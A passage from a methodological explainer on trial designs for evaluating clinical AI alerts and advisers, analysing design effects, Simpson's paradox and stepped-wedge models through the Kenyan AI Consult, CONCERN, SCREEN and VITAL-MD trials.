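Now average the outcomes of m patients from one ward. Averaging shrinks the individual part to W/m, but it leaves B alone, because all m patients have the same u. With V = B + W for the total variance, B is ρV and W is (1 − ρ)V, so the variance of the average is

ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m = (V/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m unrelated patients, the variance would be V/m. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the required number of patients. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, Donner, Birkett and Buck described it. The expression assumes clusters of equal size. When sizes vary, Hemming and Taljaard suggest using 25% more clusters.

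With 100 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The invented hospital needs about 7,340 patients if it randomizes them individually and about 14,600 if it randomizes wards.

A correlation of 0.01 is not small for a rare outcome. At a death rate of 2.9%, the total variance is 0.029 × 0.971, or 0.028. One percent of that, 0.00028, is the variance between wards, and its square root is 0.017. Wards' underlying death rates would therefore vary around the 2.9% average with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the alert's benefit of 1 point.

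Recruiting for longer on the same wards helps less and less:

| Patients per ward | Design effect | Patients needed | Wards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 8,700 | 437 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 14,600 | 146 |
| 500 | 5.99 | 44,000 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 80,700 | 81 |

A ward of m patients carries as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] unrelated patients, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a ward is equivalent to at most 100 unrelated patients. If the invented hospital has 20 wards, they are equivalent to at most 2,000 unrelated patients. The trial needs 7,340, so it could not reach 80% power on those wards however long it ran.

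The conclusion depends heavily on ρ. At 0.001, and with 500 patients per ward, the design effect falls to 1.5 and the hospital could finish in a little over a year. It should therefore estimate ρ from its own past records before it plans anything. An analyst can compare the actual variance of the ward-based estimate with the variance that the same number of unrelated patients would give, which yields the design effect, and then solve for the correlation. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* uses this method on visits to Australian general practices:

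ρ = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1)

An intracluster correlation borrowed from other studies is a poor substitute for a local estimate. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching programmes. With 100 patients per cluster, the design effect is about 2 at the bottom of that range and almost 11 at the top.

### Contamination, recruitment bias and chance imbalance

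The usual argument for randomizing clusters is contamination. If a share c of control patients in effect get the adviser, the observed difference shrinks by the factor 1 − c, so a trial that randomizes individual patients needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients as it would without contamination. With wards of 100 patients and an intracluster correlation ρ of 0.01, a cluster trial needs 1.99 times as many as that uncontaminated trial. By this rough calculation, sample size alone justifies clusters only when c is above about 29%. Below that, randomizing individuals takes fewer patients, although contamination still dilutes the estimate.

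Hemming and Taljaard note that researchers who measure contamination accurately can correct the diluted estimate. This is feasible when a control patient receives the trial drug, because somebody records the dose. It is much harder with advice, because nobody records when a doctor recognizes a patient's condition because of an earlier flag. Cluster randomization is therefore worth its drawbacks when the AI's warnings also teach clinicians.

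Contamination biases a trial toward finding no effect, but recruitment bias can bias it in either direction. When patients are randomized individually, researchers can enrol each patient before assigning them to a group. In most cluster trials, wards are assigned before patients arrive, so whoever enrols patients may know which group they will join and may unintentionally approach different kinds of people in each.

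Using software to pick the patients does not remove the problem if staff affect the software's inputs. An earlier section described nurses who took vital signs more often once the score mattered, so the model flagged an extra 250 mild cases. In a trial that randomized patients, this would happen in both groups because the same nurses care for both, but in a trial that randomized wards, it would happen only on the wards with the alert. The extra mild cases would lower the death rate among flagged patients on those wards and make a useless alert look effective, so the trial should count deaths among all admissions.

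The third difficulty is chance imbalance, which arises because few units are randomized. Suppose 4 of the hospital's 20 wards are intensive-care wards, where many of the deaths occur. If ten wards are randomly assigned to each group, there is about a 58% chance that one group will get three or all four of the intensive-care wards. The remedy is stratification, which here means randomizing the intensive-care wards separately from the others.

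With very few clusters, even a perfect result is weak evidence. Eight wards can be split four against four in 70 ways, so if the alert does nothing, the most extreme result possible has a probability of 2 in 70, or 3%. Six wards can be split three against three in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible P value is 10%. Eight clusters is therefore the theoretical minimum for a P value below 0.05, and Hemming and Taljaard advise using more. They also recommend correcting the analysis in any trial with fewer than about 40.

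### The Kenyan trial in detail

Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers because an officer could not realistically work with AI Consult for one patient and without it for the next. The record system switched the tool on or off depending on who had logged in. Officers saw patients alone in consulting rooms, which limited how much they could learn from each other. Patients did not know whether their officer had the tool.

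The main outcome, treatment failure, covered a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two physicians then judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

The researchers planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5 and aimed for 9,000 visits, about 90 for each of 100 officers. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies ρ = 0.5/89, or about 0.006.

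Of 10,591 patients who were eligible and consented, 9,347 entered the main analysis. The numbers fell as follows:

- 889 left before the groups were compared. Officers who had not joined the trial saw 570 of them, officers from both groups saw 306, and 13 could not be matched to a record.
- 11 withdrew, which left the 9,691 whom the trial counts as enrolled.
- 90 could not be reached afterwards, 61 of them in the group with the tool and 29 in the other.
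- 254 had seen more than one officer from the same group.

These exclusions matter more than their size suggests because the trial had only 196 failures. Patients who saw two officers may well be sicker than average, since some came back for a review. The group with the tool also lost 32 more patients to follow-up than the control group, while the two groups differed by only eight failures.

A configuration error in the record system also temporarily gave some control officers access to the tool. It affected 45 visits, under 1% of the control group, so it is very unlikely to have changed the result.

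Earlier exposure is a more serious source of contamination. Korom and colleagues' study ran in the same clinic network and gave half its clinicians the tool until April 18, 2025, four days before the trial began. Many of the trial's 103 officers must have taken part in both studies. If the trial's randomization did not account for the earlier assignment, roughly half the control group had just spent weeks learning from an almost identical tool. That would reduce the difference between the groups by an unknown amount.

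### Why the odds ratio points the other way

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), and the odds ratio from the raw counts is 1.08. The published odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and officer, is 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their patient counts by clinic suggest a reason. Randomization produced two equal groups of officers but did not divide each clinic's patients equally between them. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401. The split was 329 to 24 at Kawangware and 90 to 585 at Pipeline. If patients failed treatment more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because they arrived sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics.

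The table divides the 16 clinics into those where officers with the tool saw more patients and those where they saw fewer. The patient numbers and the bottom row are real. The split of failures between the two sets of clinics is invented to show how the reversal could arise.

| | Without the tool: patients | Failures | With the tool: patients | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics, more patients with the tool | 1,511 | 52 (3.4%) | 3,291 | 87 (2.6%) |
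| Eight clinics, fewer patients with the tool | 3,143 | 42 (1.3%) | 1,402 | 15 (1.1%) |
| All 16 clinics | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in both sets of clinics, with odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.80, but worse overall, because 70% of its patients came from the clinics where failure was more common. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, which gives an odds ratio close to 0.77.

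Adjusting for individual officers could also have contributed, if a few busy officers with the tool happened to have difficult patients. Even when the groups are perfectly balanced, an odds ratio for patients of the same clinic and officer can differ from one for the whole population. This effect cannot explain the reversal, because it only moves the population odds ratio closer to 1, never past it.

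The adjusted estimate is better because comparing within clinics removes a difference unrelated to the tool. It is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these 14 estimates are not independent evidence, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, as it should when a clinic has only a handful of failures.

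Randomizing within each clinic would have prevented most of the imbalance. Korom and colleagues did this in 2025, though the groups still differed somewhat by region. The clinics along Thika Road accounted for 43% of visits with the tool and 34% of visits without it.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

Process measures record what clinicians do, and outcome measures record what happens to patients. The Kenyan trial found a clear effect on one process measure, the quality of notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness.

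The 2025 study had found the same kind of improvement. It compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In the first month, when Penda only trained staff and fixed faults, the reductions were about 6% and 4%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. They grew after managers began coaching clinicians and telling them how often they left red alerts unresolved, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and the feedback. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in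 that trial's design or analysis.

Patients in the 2025 study reported similar results in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Good notes may not lead to good outcomes, for several reasons. The simplest is that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own, a point Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

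From the 2025 figures, Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error per 13.9 visits (7.2 per 100), a 13% reduction. This implies that the raters saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better, so most of these errors evidently made no difference that a patient would notice within eight days.

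This also limits the possible benefit. If every treatment error were equally dangerous, removing 13% of errors could prevent at most 13% of failures, even if errors caused every failure. Failure would fall from 2.0% to 1.74% at best, and a trial would need about 85,000 patients to detect that, before any design effect. The adjusted estimate of a 23% fall in the odds exceeds this limit, so either the tool is better at preventing dangerous errors than harmless ones, it helps in some other way, or chance inflated the estimate.

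The ratings may also have measured writing as much as care. AI Consult reads the notes and flags missing information, and officers could copy parts of its suggestions into the record. A fuller note could then get a better rating even if the patient left with the same prescription. The trial's measures of treatment and diagnosis fit this explanation. Correct antibiotic treatment of feverish patients was no more common with the tool (42% against 46%), and neither were new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, however, and antibiotic costs per patient were 15 US cents lower with the tool, so it may have had some effect on prescribing. The panel reviewed officers' responses to 1,000 red alerts and judged only 284 justified.

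The choice of outcome also matters, because some benefits arrive long after 14 days and some concern a problem other than the one that brought the patient in. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who saw the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri for a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert pointed to his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says he would have gone home without the alert. If he had, and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, a trial might well have recorded the visit as a success.

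Patients' own reports can make poor care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given medicines the raters judged inappropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expected a drug and didn't get one may have gone elsewhere to get it.

Process measures remain useful when other trials have already linked the process to the outcome. If an adviser gets more patients a drug that is known to save lives, counting prescriptions is an efficient way to evaluate the adviser. Trials have not established such a link for ratings of clinical notes.

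### CONCERN: fewer deaths in a ward-randomized trial

The largest reported benefit from an AI adviser assigned by cluster comes from *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). Every hour, the CONCERN model produces a green, yellow or red score based on signs that nurses are worried. A nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the ward's rule is every six, or who withholds a scheduled heart drug, has often noticed something that the measurements do not yet show.

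The researchers randomized 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, 37 to show the score and 37 to usual care. Each of the two hospital systems ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. In 60,893 hospital stays, the instantaneous risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score (hazard ratio 0.644, confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Stays were also shorter, averaging 6.6 days instead of 7.2, and slightly fewer patients developed sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the score, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier rescue.

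The comparison is harder to interpret than the headline figure suggests, mainly because patients moved between units. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had planned a time-series analysis. In the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) explain that they dropped the unit-level analysis because so many patients passed through several units, and analysed individual stays instead. A patient's group could change during the stay, and each event counted toward the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The researchers kept one version of the model throughout, although the protocol had allowed an update every three months.

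The first weakness is that the death counts, 181 with the score and 265 without it, include only patients whose first recorded event was death. Deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis, transfers to intensive care and live discharges add up to exactly the number of stays in each group, so each stay is counted once. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there three days later counts as a transfer.

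This could make an alert appear to save lives when it only changes where people die. Suppose 100 patients would die on the wards, and the alert sends 30 of them to intensive care, where they die anyway. Deaths as a first event fall from 100 to 70. In the trial, the adjusted ratios correspond to about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers in the group with the score than it would have had without it. Most of the extra transferred patients presumably survived, so relabelling could explain a good part of the reduction but is unlikely to explain all of it.

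Exclusions might have had a similar effect. The researchers left out patients who had received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. Staff who see a red score may discuss such an order earlier, and if the patient agrees to one and then dies, the death isn't counted. If the score led staff to give up too soon on some patients, as in deployment B, this exclusion would hide many of the resulting deaths.

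The groups also differed at the start. Randomization was stratified by hospital system but not by type of unit, and it assigned 9 intensive-care units to the score and 12 to usual care. Usual-care patients also had somewhat more chronic illness. The analysis adjusts for both differences.

The design effect raises a further doubt. Rossetti and colleagues state that all their analyses accounted for clustering by unit. For unrelated patients, the standard error of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly

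√(1/deaths in one group + 1/deaths in the other) = √(1/181 + 1/265) = 0.096

which gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.78, the same as the published one. The intervals for sepsis, cardiac arrest and transfers also match this formula almost exactly. So the published intervals are about as narrow as they would be if patients on the same unit had nothing in common.

With an average of 823 stays per unit, even a small correlation within units would matter. The upper confidence limit would reach 1 at a design effect of about 5.4, or ρ of about 0.005, which is close to the value implied by the Kenyan planning. The simple formula is only a rough guide here, because patients crossed between groups and adjusting for intensive care removes much of the difference between units. Still, the evidence for fewer deaths is weaker than a P value below 0.0001 implies.

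CONCERN probably did some good, since stays were shorter and several results were in the same direction, but the 35.6% figure probably overstates its effect on deaths. A more convincing analysis would count every death in hospital, whatever came before it, and keep each patient in the group of the first unit that admitted them. Moves between groups would then dilute the estimate without biasing it in the score's favour.

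### What a null result shows

A result that is not statistically significant can come from an adviser that has no effect or from a trial too small to detect one, and the confidence interval helps tell these apart. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues found an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The halving of failures that the trial was planned around lies outside the interval for the odds ratio, so the trial is good evidence against an effect that large. Across the roughly 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year, the remaining range runs from about 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. Given that range and the model's cost of 4 cents per patient, a clinic manager could reasonably keep the tool without claiming that it has been shown to help.

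The trial provides much less evidence about rare harms. Hospitalization or death occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial cannot rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds. Two outside academics hired by the sponsor to examine an extension of the trial calculated that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial's partners decided against extending it.

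Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the research team, gave Michigan Public a sample size of about 139,000. The article links it to treatment failures, but it fits hospitalizations and deaths better. By the standard formula, detecting a 23% reduction in hospitalizations and deaths would take about 143,000 patients before any design effect. Detecting the same reduction in treatment failures would take about 26,000 unrelated patients, or about 40,000 with the planned design effect of 1.5.

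Those 40,000 patients could not all have come from the same 103 officers, even if the trial had stayed open at Penda for years. At ρ = 0.006, one officer's patients, however many, provide at most as much information as about 180 unrelated patients, so 103 officers provide at most the equivalent of about 18,000. The trial would have needed some 440 officers with 90 patients each, which would have meant including other clinic networks.

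The Kenyan result may not hold elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there is less to improve than in many public or rural clinics. The trial also tested GPT-4o, and later models may give better advice, though whether the trial's result applies to them is a separate question.

The invented hospital could mistake a null result for evidence that the alert doesn't work. Suppose it assigns 10 of its 20 wards to the alert for a year, and the alert halves deaths among flagged patients, saving 1 life per 100 admissions. With 500 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, the standard error of the difference in death rates is about 0.75 percentage points. The trial would have roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching significance, and if it didn't, the hospital might discard an alert that could save 100 lives a year. Comparing each ward with its own earlier death rate would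 remove part of the variation between wards. The hospital can build this comparison into the trial by starting every ward without the alert and switching each one to it at a random date.

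## Introducing the adviser in random order over time

A stepped-wedge trial starts every cluster without the adviser, then introduces it in stages, in random order, until every cluster has it. Suppose the invented hospital randomly divides its 20 wards into four groups of five and splits a year into five periods. In the schedule below, 0 means a group's clinicians do not see the flags and 1 means they do.

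| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column compares different wards in the same months, as in a parallel cluster trial, where every ward keeps one assignment throughout. Each row compares the same wards before and after their switch. Using only the columns would mix the alert's effect with differences between wards, and using only the rows would mix it with everything else that changed during the year.

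### The standard model

The statisticians Hussey and Hughes published the usual way of combining the two comparisons in 2007. For ward i in period j,

death rate = μ + α_i + β_j + θ × X_ij + ε_ij

- X_ij is the 0 or 1 in the schedule, and θ is the effect of the adviser, which the trial sets out to estimate.
- μ is the average death rate in period 1.
- α_i, the cluster effect, is the gap between ward i and the average ward. It absorbs whatever stays constant about a ward, such as the higher death rate in intensive care.
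- β_j, the period effect, is the change since period 1 that all wards share. It absorbs a winter virus or a hospital-wide improvement in nursing.
- ε_ij is chance variation.

The analysis has no term for a change that affects a single ward, such as a new head nurse. If the change coincides with that ward's switch, the estimate of θ includes its effect. Because the dates are randomized, such coincidences happen by chance, and their effects tend to average out over 40 wards but not over four.

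Hussey and Hughes estimate a separate effect for each period (a fixed effect). They treat the cluster effects as random draws from a distribution with variance B, the between-ward variance in the intracluster correlation.

### A false benefit from a falling death rate

Without the period effect, the analysis can go badly wrong. Suppose the death rate on every ward falls from 3.0% in period 1 to 2.6% in period 5, in steps of 0.1 point, and the alert does nothing. Of the ten cells in the schedule without the alert, four are in period 1, three in period 2, two in period 3 and one in period 4. Their average death rate is

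(4 × 3.0 + 3 × 2.9 + 2 × 2.8 + 1 × 2.7) / 10 = 2.90%

The ten cells with the alert lean the other way, toward the later periods:

(1 × 2.9 + 2 × 2.8 + 3 × 2.7 + 4 × 2.6) / 10 = 2.70%

The crude comparison makes a useless alert appear to save two lives per 1,000 patients, and adding more patients would only make this false result look more certain.

The standard model avoids the error by comparing the change in a ward's death rate when it switches with the change elsewhere over the same period. Between periods 1 and 2, the rate falls by 0.1 point in group A, but it falls by the same amount in groups B, C and D, which have not switched. The difference between the two changes is zero, as it is at each later switch.

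Hospital death rates do drift in this way. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examines 718,000 patients of NHS hospital trusts between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced sepsis screening tools. When the researchers used an interrupted time series to account for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three trusts with a new tool.

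Background mortality can also rise during a trial, and then the crude comparison hides a benefit. The largest stepped-wedge trial of a sepsis alert ran through the first two years of COVID-19.

### SCREEN: a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the SCREEN trial, which began in October 2019 in five hospitals of Saudi Arabia's National Guard. The sepsis alert used a fixed score called qSOFA rather than a learned model. Patients received one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness, and two points within 12 hours triggered the alert. The nurse and the doctor both had to acknowledge it. On wards that had not yet switched to showing alerts, the software recorded them without displaying them.

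The researchers randomized 45 wards in nine groups of five. All wards hid the alert for the first two months, then one more group began showing it every two months. The analysis covered 43 wards and 60,055 admissions, according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials.

| | Alert visible | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| Deaths in hospital within 90 days | 937 (3.2%) | 961 (3.1%) |
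| Patients admitted with COVID-19 | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Patients who met the alert rule | 4,299 (14.6%) | 5,394 (17.6%) |

The crude death rates are nearly equal (relative risk about 1.01). After adjustment, the relative risk was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), so all of the reported benefit comes from the adjustment. If the 29,442 patients with the alert had died at the same rate as those without it, 924 would have died, 13 fewer than did. The adjusted figure implies that about 1,100 of them would have died without the alert.

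There was good reason to adjust. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, the physician Adam Cifu points out that most patients without the alert came in 2019 and early 2020, and most patients with it in late 2020 and early 2021. The group with the alert had about 1,900 more COVID-19 patients than it would have had at the other group's rate. If those patients' risk of death was about 9 percentage points higher than other patients', which is believable for people in hospital with COVID-19 at the time, they alone would account for the gap between 924 and 1,100 deaths.

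Other figures make a 15% reduction harder to believe. Patients in the group with the alert appeared sicker, so a larger share of them should have met the alert rule, but the share was smaller. The alert may have changed how nurses recorded vital signs, or prompted treatment that kept patients from deteriorating, or those patients may not have been as much sicker as they appeared.

The effect is also surprisingly large given how clinicians changed their care. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in older records, patients who met the rule accounted for about half of all deaths. The plan assumes that the alert can help only these patients, so a 15% fall in all deaths would require a fall of about 30% in theirs. With the alert, 14.4% of patients who met the rule received intravenous fluids within 12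 hours, compared with 6.8% without it. Lactate tests were also more common (14.2% against 10.3%), as were new antibiotics (80.8% against 72.2%). These are real changes in care, but it would be remarkable if they prevented almost a third of these patients' deaths.

The model may also not fully separate the alert's effect from changes over time. The analysis plan has fixed effects for the hospital and for whether a ward was treating COVID-19 patients, and random effects for wards and periods, but it lists no fixed effect for each calendar period. A random period effect treats the periods as draws unrelated to the alert, but in a stepped-wedge trial the later periods always have more wards with the alert. If the random effect describes each ward's own fluctuations, it does not absorb a trend that all wards share, and the result may depend heavily on how well a single marker for COVID-19 wards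 captures the pandemic's effect on mortality. Critical Care Reviews describes the published analysis as accounting for period effects. The most useful check would be the same estimate with a separate fixed effect for every period.

The adjusted results also include possible harms. With the alert, the odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis 20% higher, and the odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause, 30% higher, though fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. These estimates rely on the same kind of adjustment as the estimate for deaths, so a reader who accepts the benefit should take the harms seriously too.

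SCREEN makes a modest benefit plausible and a large increase in deaths unlikely. Cifu concludes that the trial should not change hospital systems, partly because it counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

### Prompts for conversations about serious illness

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used the schedule of four groups and five periods in a University of Pennsylvania trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. They wanted cancer doctors to hold more serious-illness conversations, which are structured talks about what patients understand of their prognosis and want from treatment. They sorted nine clinics into eight groups and switched two groups to the intervention every four weeks.

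A model used the health record to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and a risk of 10% or more counted as high. Before the switch, the model ran but clinicians did not see its predictions. After the switch, clinicians received a weekly email that compared how many conversations they and their peers had held and listed up to six high-risk patients due the following week. They also received a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment unless they opted out.

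*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. Conversations took place at 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch (59 of 1,754) and at 13.5% afterwards (510 of 3,765).

These percentages overstate the effect. They correspond to an odds ratio of about 4.5, but after adjustment for clinic group and period it was 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72), which would raise a rate of 3.4% to about 8%. The unadjusted ratio is higher partly because most of the later appointments were in clinics that switched early. In the first 16 weeks of the rollout, gastrointestinal cancer clinics accounted for 5% of appointments without the prompts and 20% of those with them. The cluster effect removes such differences. An increase from 3.4% to about 8% is still a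 clear change in behaviour, and it would remain under any plausible choice of model.

The claim that the effect lasted is less secure. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17, so the remaining 24 weeks had no comparison group. Conversation rates stayed nearly four times as high as at the start, but that is a before-and-after comparison, and the period extends into the start of the pandemic in spring 2020.

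The trial also cannot show how much the model contributed. Conversations became more common among patients the model had not flagged (from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments), perhaps because doctors received the emails about peers or had begun to think about prognosis more often. Such a spillover would have contaminated the control group if the researchers had randomized patients.

Patients who died after the switch were less likely to have received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks (7.5% against 10.4%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25, a much stronger effect than the 0.70 from the raw figures. In separate analyses of high-risk and other patients, the odds ratios were 0.37 and 0.84, so the overall estimate is more extreme than either. The adjusted figure is probably unstable, because only 24 of the patients who died before the switch had received these drugs in that period.

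### When the effect grows as staff learn

The standard model has a single θ, which assumes that the adviser has its full effect at once and keeps it. Clinicians may need months to learn how to use an alert. Let d₁ be the effect in the first period after a switch, d₂ the effect in the second, and so on. If the analysis relies only on changes within wards, the estimate for the invented hospital's schedule works out as

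estimate = 1.0 × d₁ + 0.3 × d₂ − 0.1 × d₃ − 0.2 × d₄

The model gives the largest weight to the effect in the period when staff know the alert least, and negative weight to the effects in later periods. This happens because, late in the trial, newly switched wards are compared mostly with wards that already have the alert. When group A keeps improving in periods 4 and 5, the model counts part of that improvement as a hospital-wide trend.

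If the alert lowers the death rate by 0.25 points in its first period on a ward, then by 0.5, 0.75 and 1 point, the average reduction over the ten cells with the alert is 0.5 points. The formula gives 0.125, which is smaller than the effect in any period. With a random cluster effect and an intracluster correlation of 0.01, the estimate is about 0.19, still far too low. If instead staff tire of the alert and the effect shrinks from 1 point to 0.25, the formula gives 1.125, which is larger than the effect in any period.

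A trial now under way in Brazil allows for this. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for LuAna, an AI reader that helps general practitioners find abnormalities on chest X-rays. Nine cities switch to it at monthly intervals. The statistical model has separate terms for calendar time and time since each city's rollout. Including both makes the estimates less precise, because the same data must support more of them.

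LuAna has another safeguard. After a city switches, doctors record their own reading of each X-ray before they see the AI's, and then record a final one. Both readings come from the same doctor and the same image, so no trend can distort the difference between them. The first readings may also show whether doctors improve on their own, although a doctor who knows the AI's reading will follow may look less carefully.

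### Model updates, few clusters and patients in both phases

Updating the model mid-trial creates a similar problem. Only wards that have already switched receive the new version, so θ becomes a mixture of the two versions' effects, in proportions that depend on the date of the update. Bueno da Silva and colleagues fix LuAna's weights and thresholds for the whole trial, so the version they evaluate may be out of date when the results appear. A hospital that must update could treat the new version as another intervention and introduce it in random order too.

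Trials that randomize whole hospitals are especially likely to have too few clusters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one such trial, VITAL-MD, in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. It tests software that uses four vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Only four hospitals took part, and they started using the software one at a time during the trial, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The first results should appear in 2027. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the Korean company that makes the software.

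Four hospitals can switch in only 24 orders, so a test that relies only on the random order cannot produce a P value below 1 in 24, or 4.2%. It reaches that minimum only if the actual order gives the strongest result of all 24. The planned analysis can produce smaller P values because it also assumes that the statistical model is right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that four hospitals give an imprecise estimate of the variation between hospitals, and they plan a correction for small samples.

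The main analysis includes only patients whose score crosses the alert threshold at least once. More frequent vital-sign checks after the switch could therefore add mild cases and make the software look more effective than it is. Kim and colleagues also plan an analysis of all admissions, which avoids this problem and deserves at least as much attention.

Some patients are in hospital when their ward switches, so they belong to both phases. SCREEN counted each patient under the status of the first ward that admitted them, even after a transfer. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect. Nurses acknowledged an alert for 12% of patients in the hidden-alert group who met the alert rule, presumably because those patients had moved to a ward with visible alerts or their own ward had switched.

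VITAL-MD leaves a seven-day gap around each switch and excludes patients who were in hospital during both phases from its main analysis, though not from its secondary ones. Excluding them can bias the comparison, because patients still in hospital on the day of a switch tend to be sicker. Suppose a group of wards admits 500 patients in its last period without the alert, and 15 die. If 30 of the 500 are still in hospital at the switch and account for 5 of the 15 deaths, excluding them leaves 10 deaths among 470 patients. The measured death rate without the alert drops from 3.0% to 2.1%, which would hide much of a real benefit.

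### How many patients the design needs

Because each ward serves as its own comparison, stable differences between wards do much less damage than they do in a parallel trial. Let w be the number of wards in each of the four groups, B the variance between wards, and S the chance variance of one ward's death rate in one period. For the schedule above, Hussey and Hughes's method gives

variance of the stepped-wedge estimate = (S / w) × (2S + 10B) / (5S + 15B)

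A parallel trial on the same wards for the same year, with half of them having the alert throughout, gives

variance of the parallel estimate = (S / 5 + B) / w

If wards do not differ (B = 0), the stepped-wedge variance is 0.4 × S / w and the parallel variance is 0.2 × S / w, so the stepped-wedge trial needs twice as many patients. As B grows, the stepped-wedge variance never exceeds two-thirds of S / w, but the parallel variance grows without limit.

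The table applies both formulas to the invented hospital, which has 20 wards, 10,000 admissions in a year and an alert that saves one life per 100 admissions.

| Intracluster correlation | Power, stepped-wedge trial | Power, parallel trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 58% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 10% |

The two designs are equally good at a correlation of about 0.003. At 0.01, the stepped-wedge trial would reach 80% power with about 23,000 patients, or a little over two years of admissions, but the parallel trial could never reach that power with 20 wards.

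VITAL-MD, for example, depends on this advantage. Its planners assumed that the software would reduce cardiac arrests among flagged patients from 6.7% to 4.0%, with a correlation of 0.01 within hospitals. They calculated that about 7,000 flagged patients would give 80% power, and Hussey and Hughes's formula gives a similar number. In a parallel trial, four hospitals would provide at most as much information as 400 unrelated patients, but detecting that reduction takes about 2,200.

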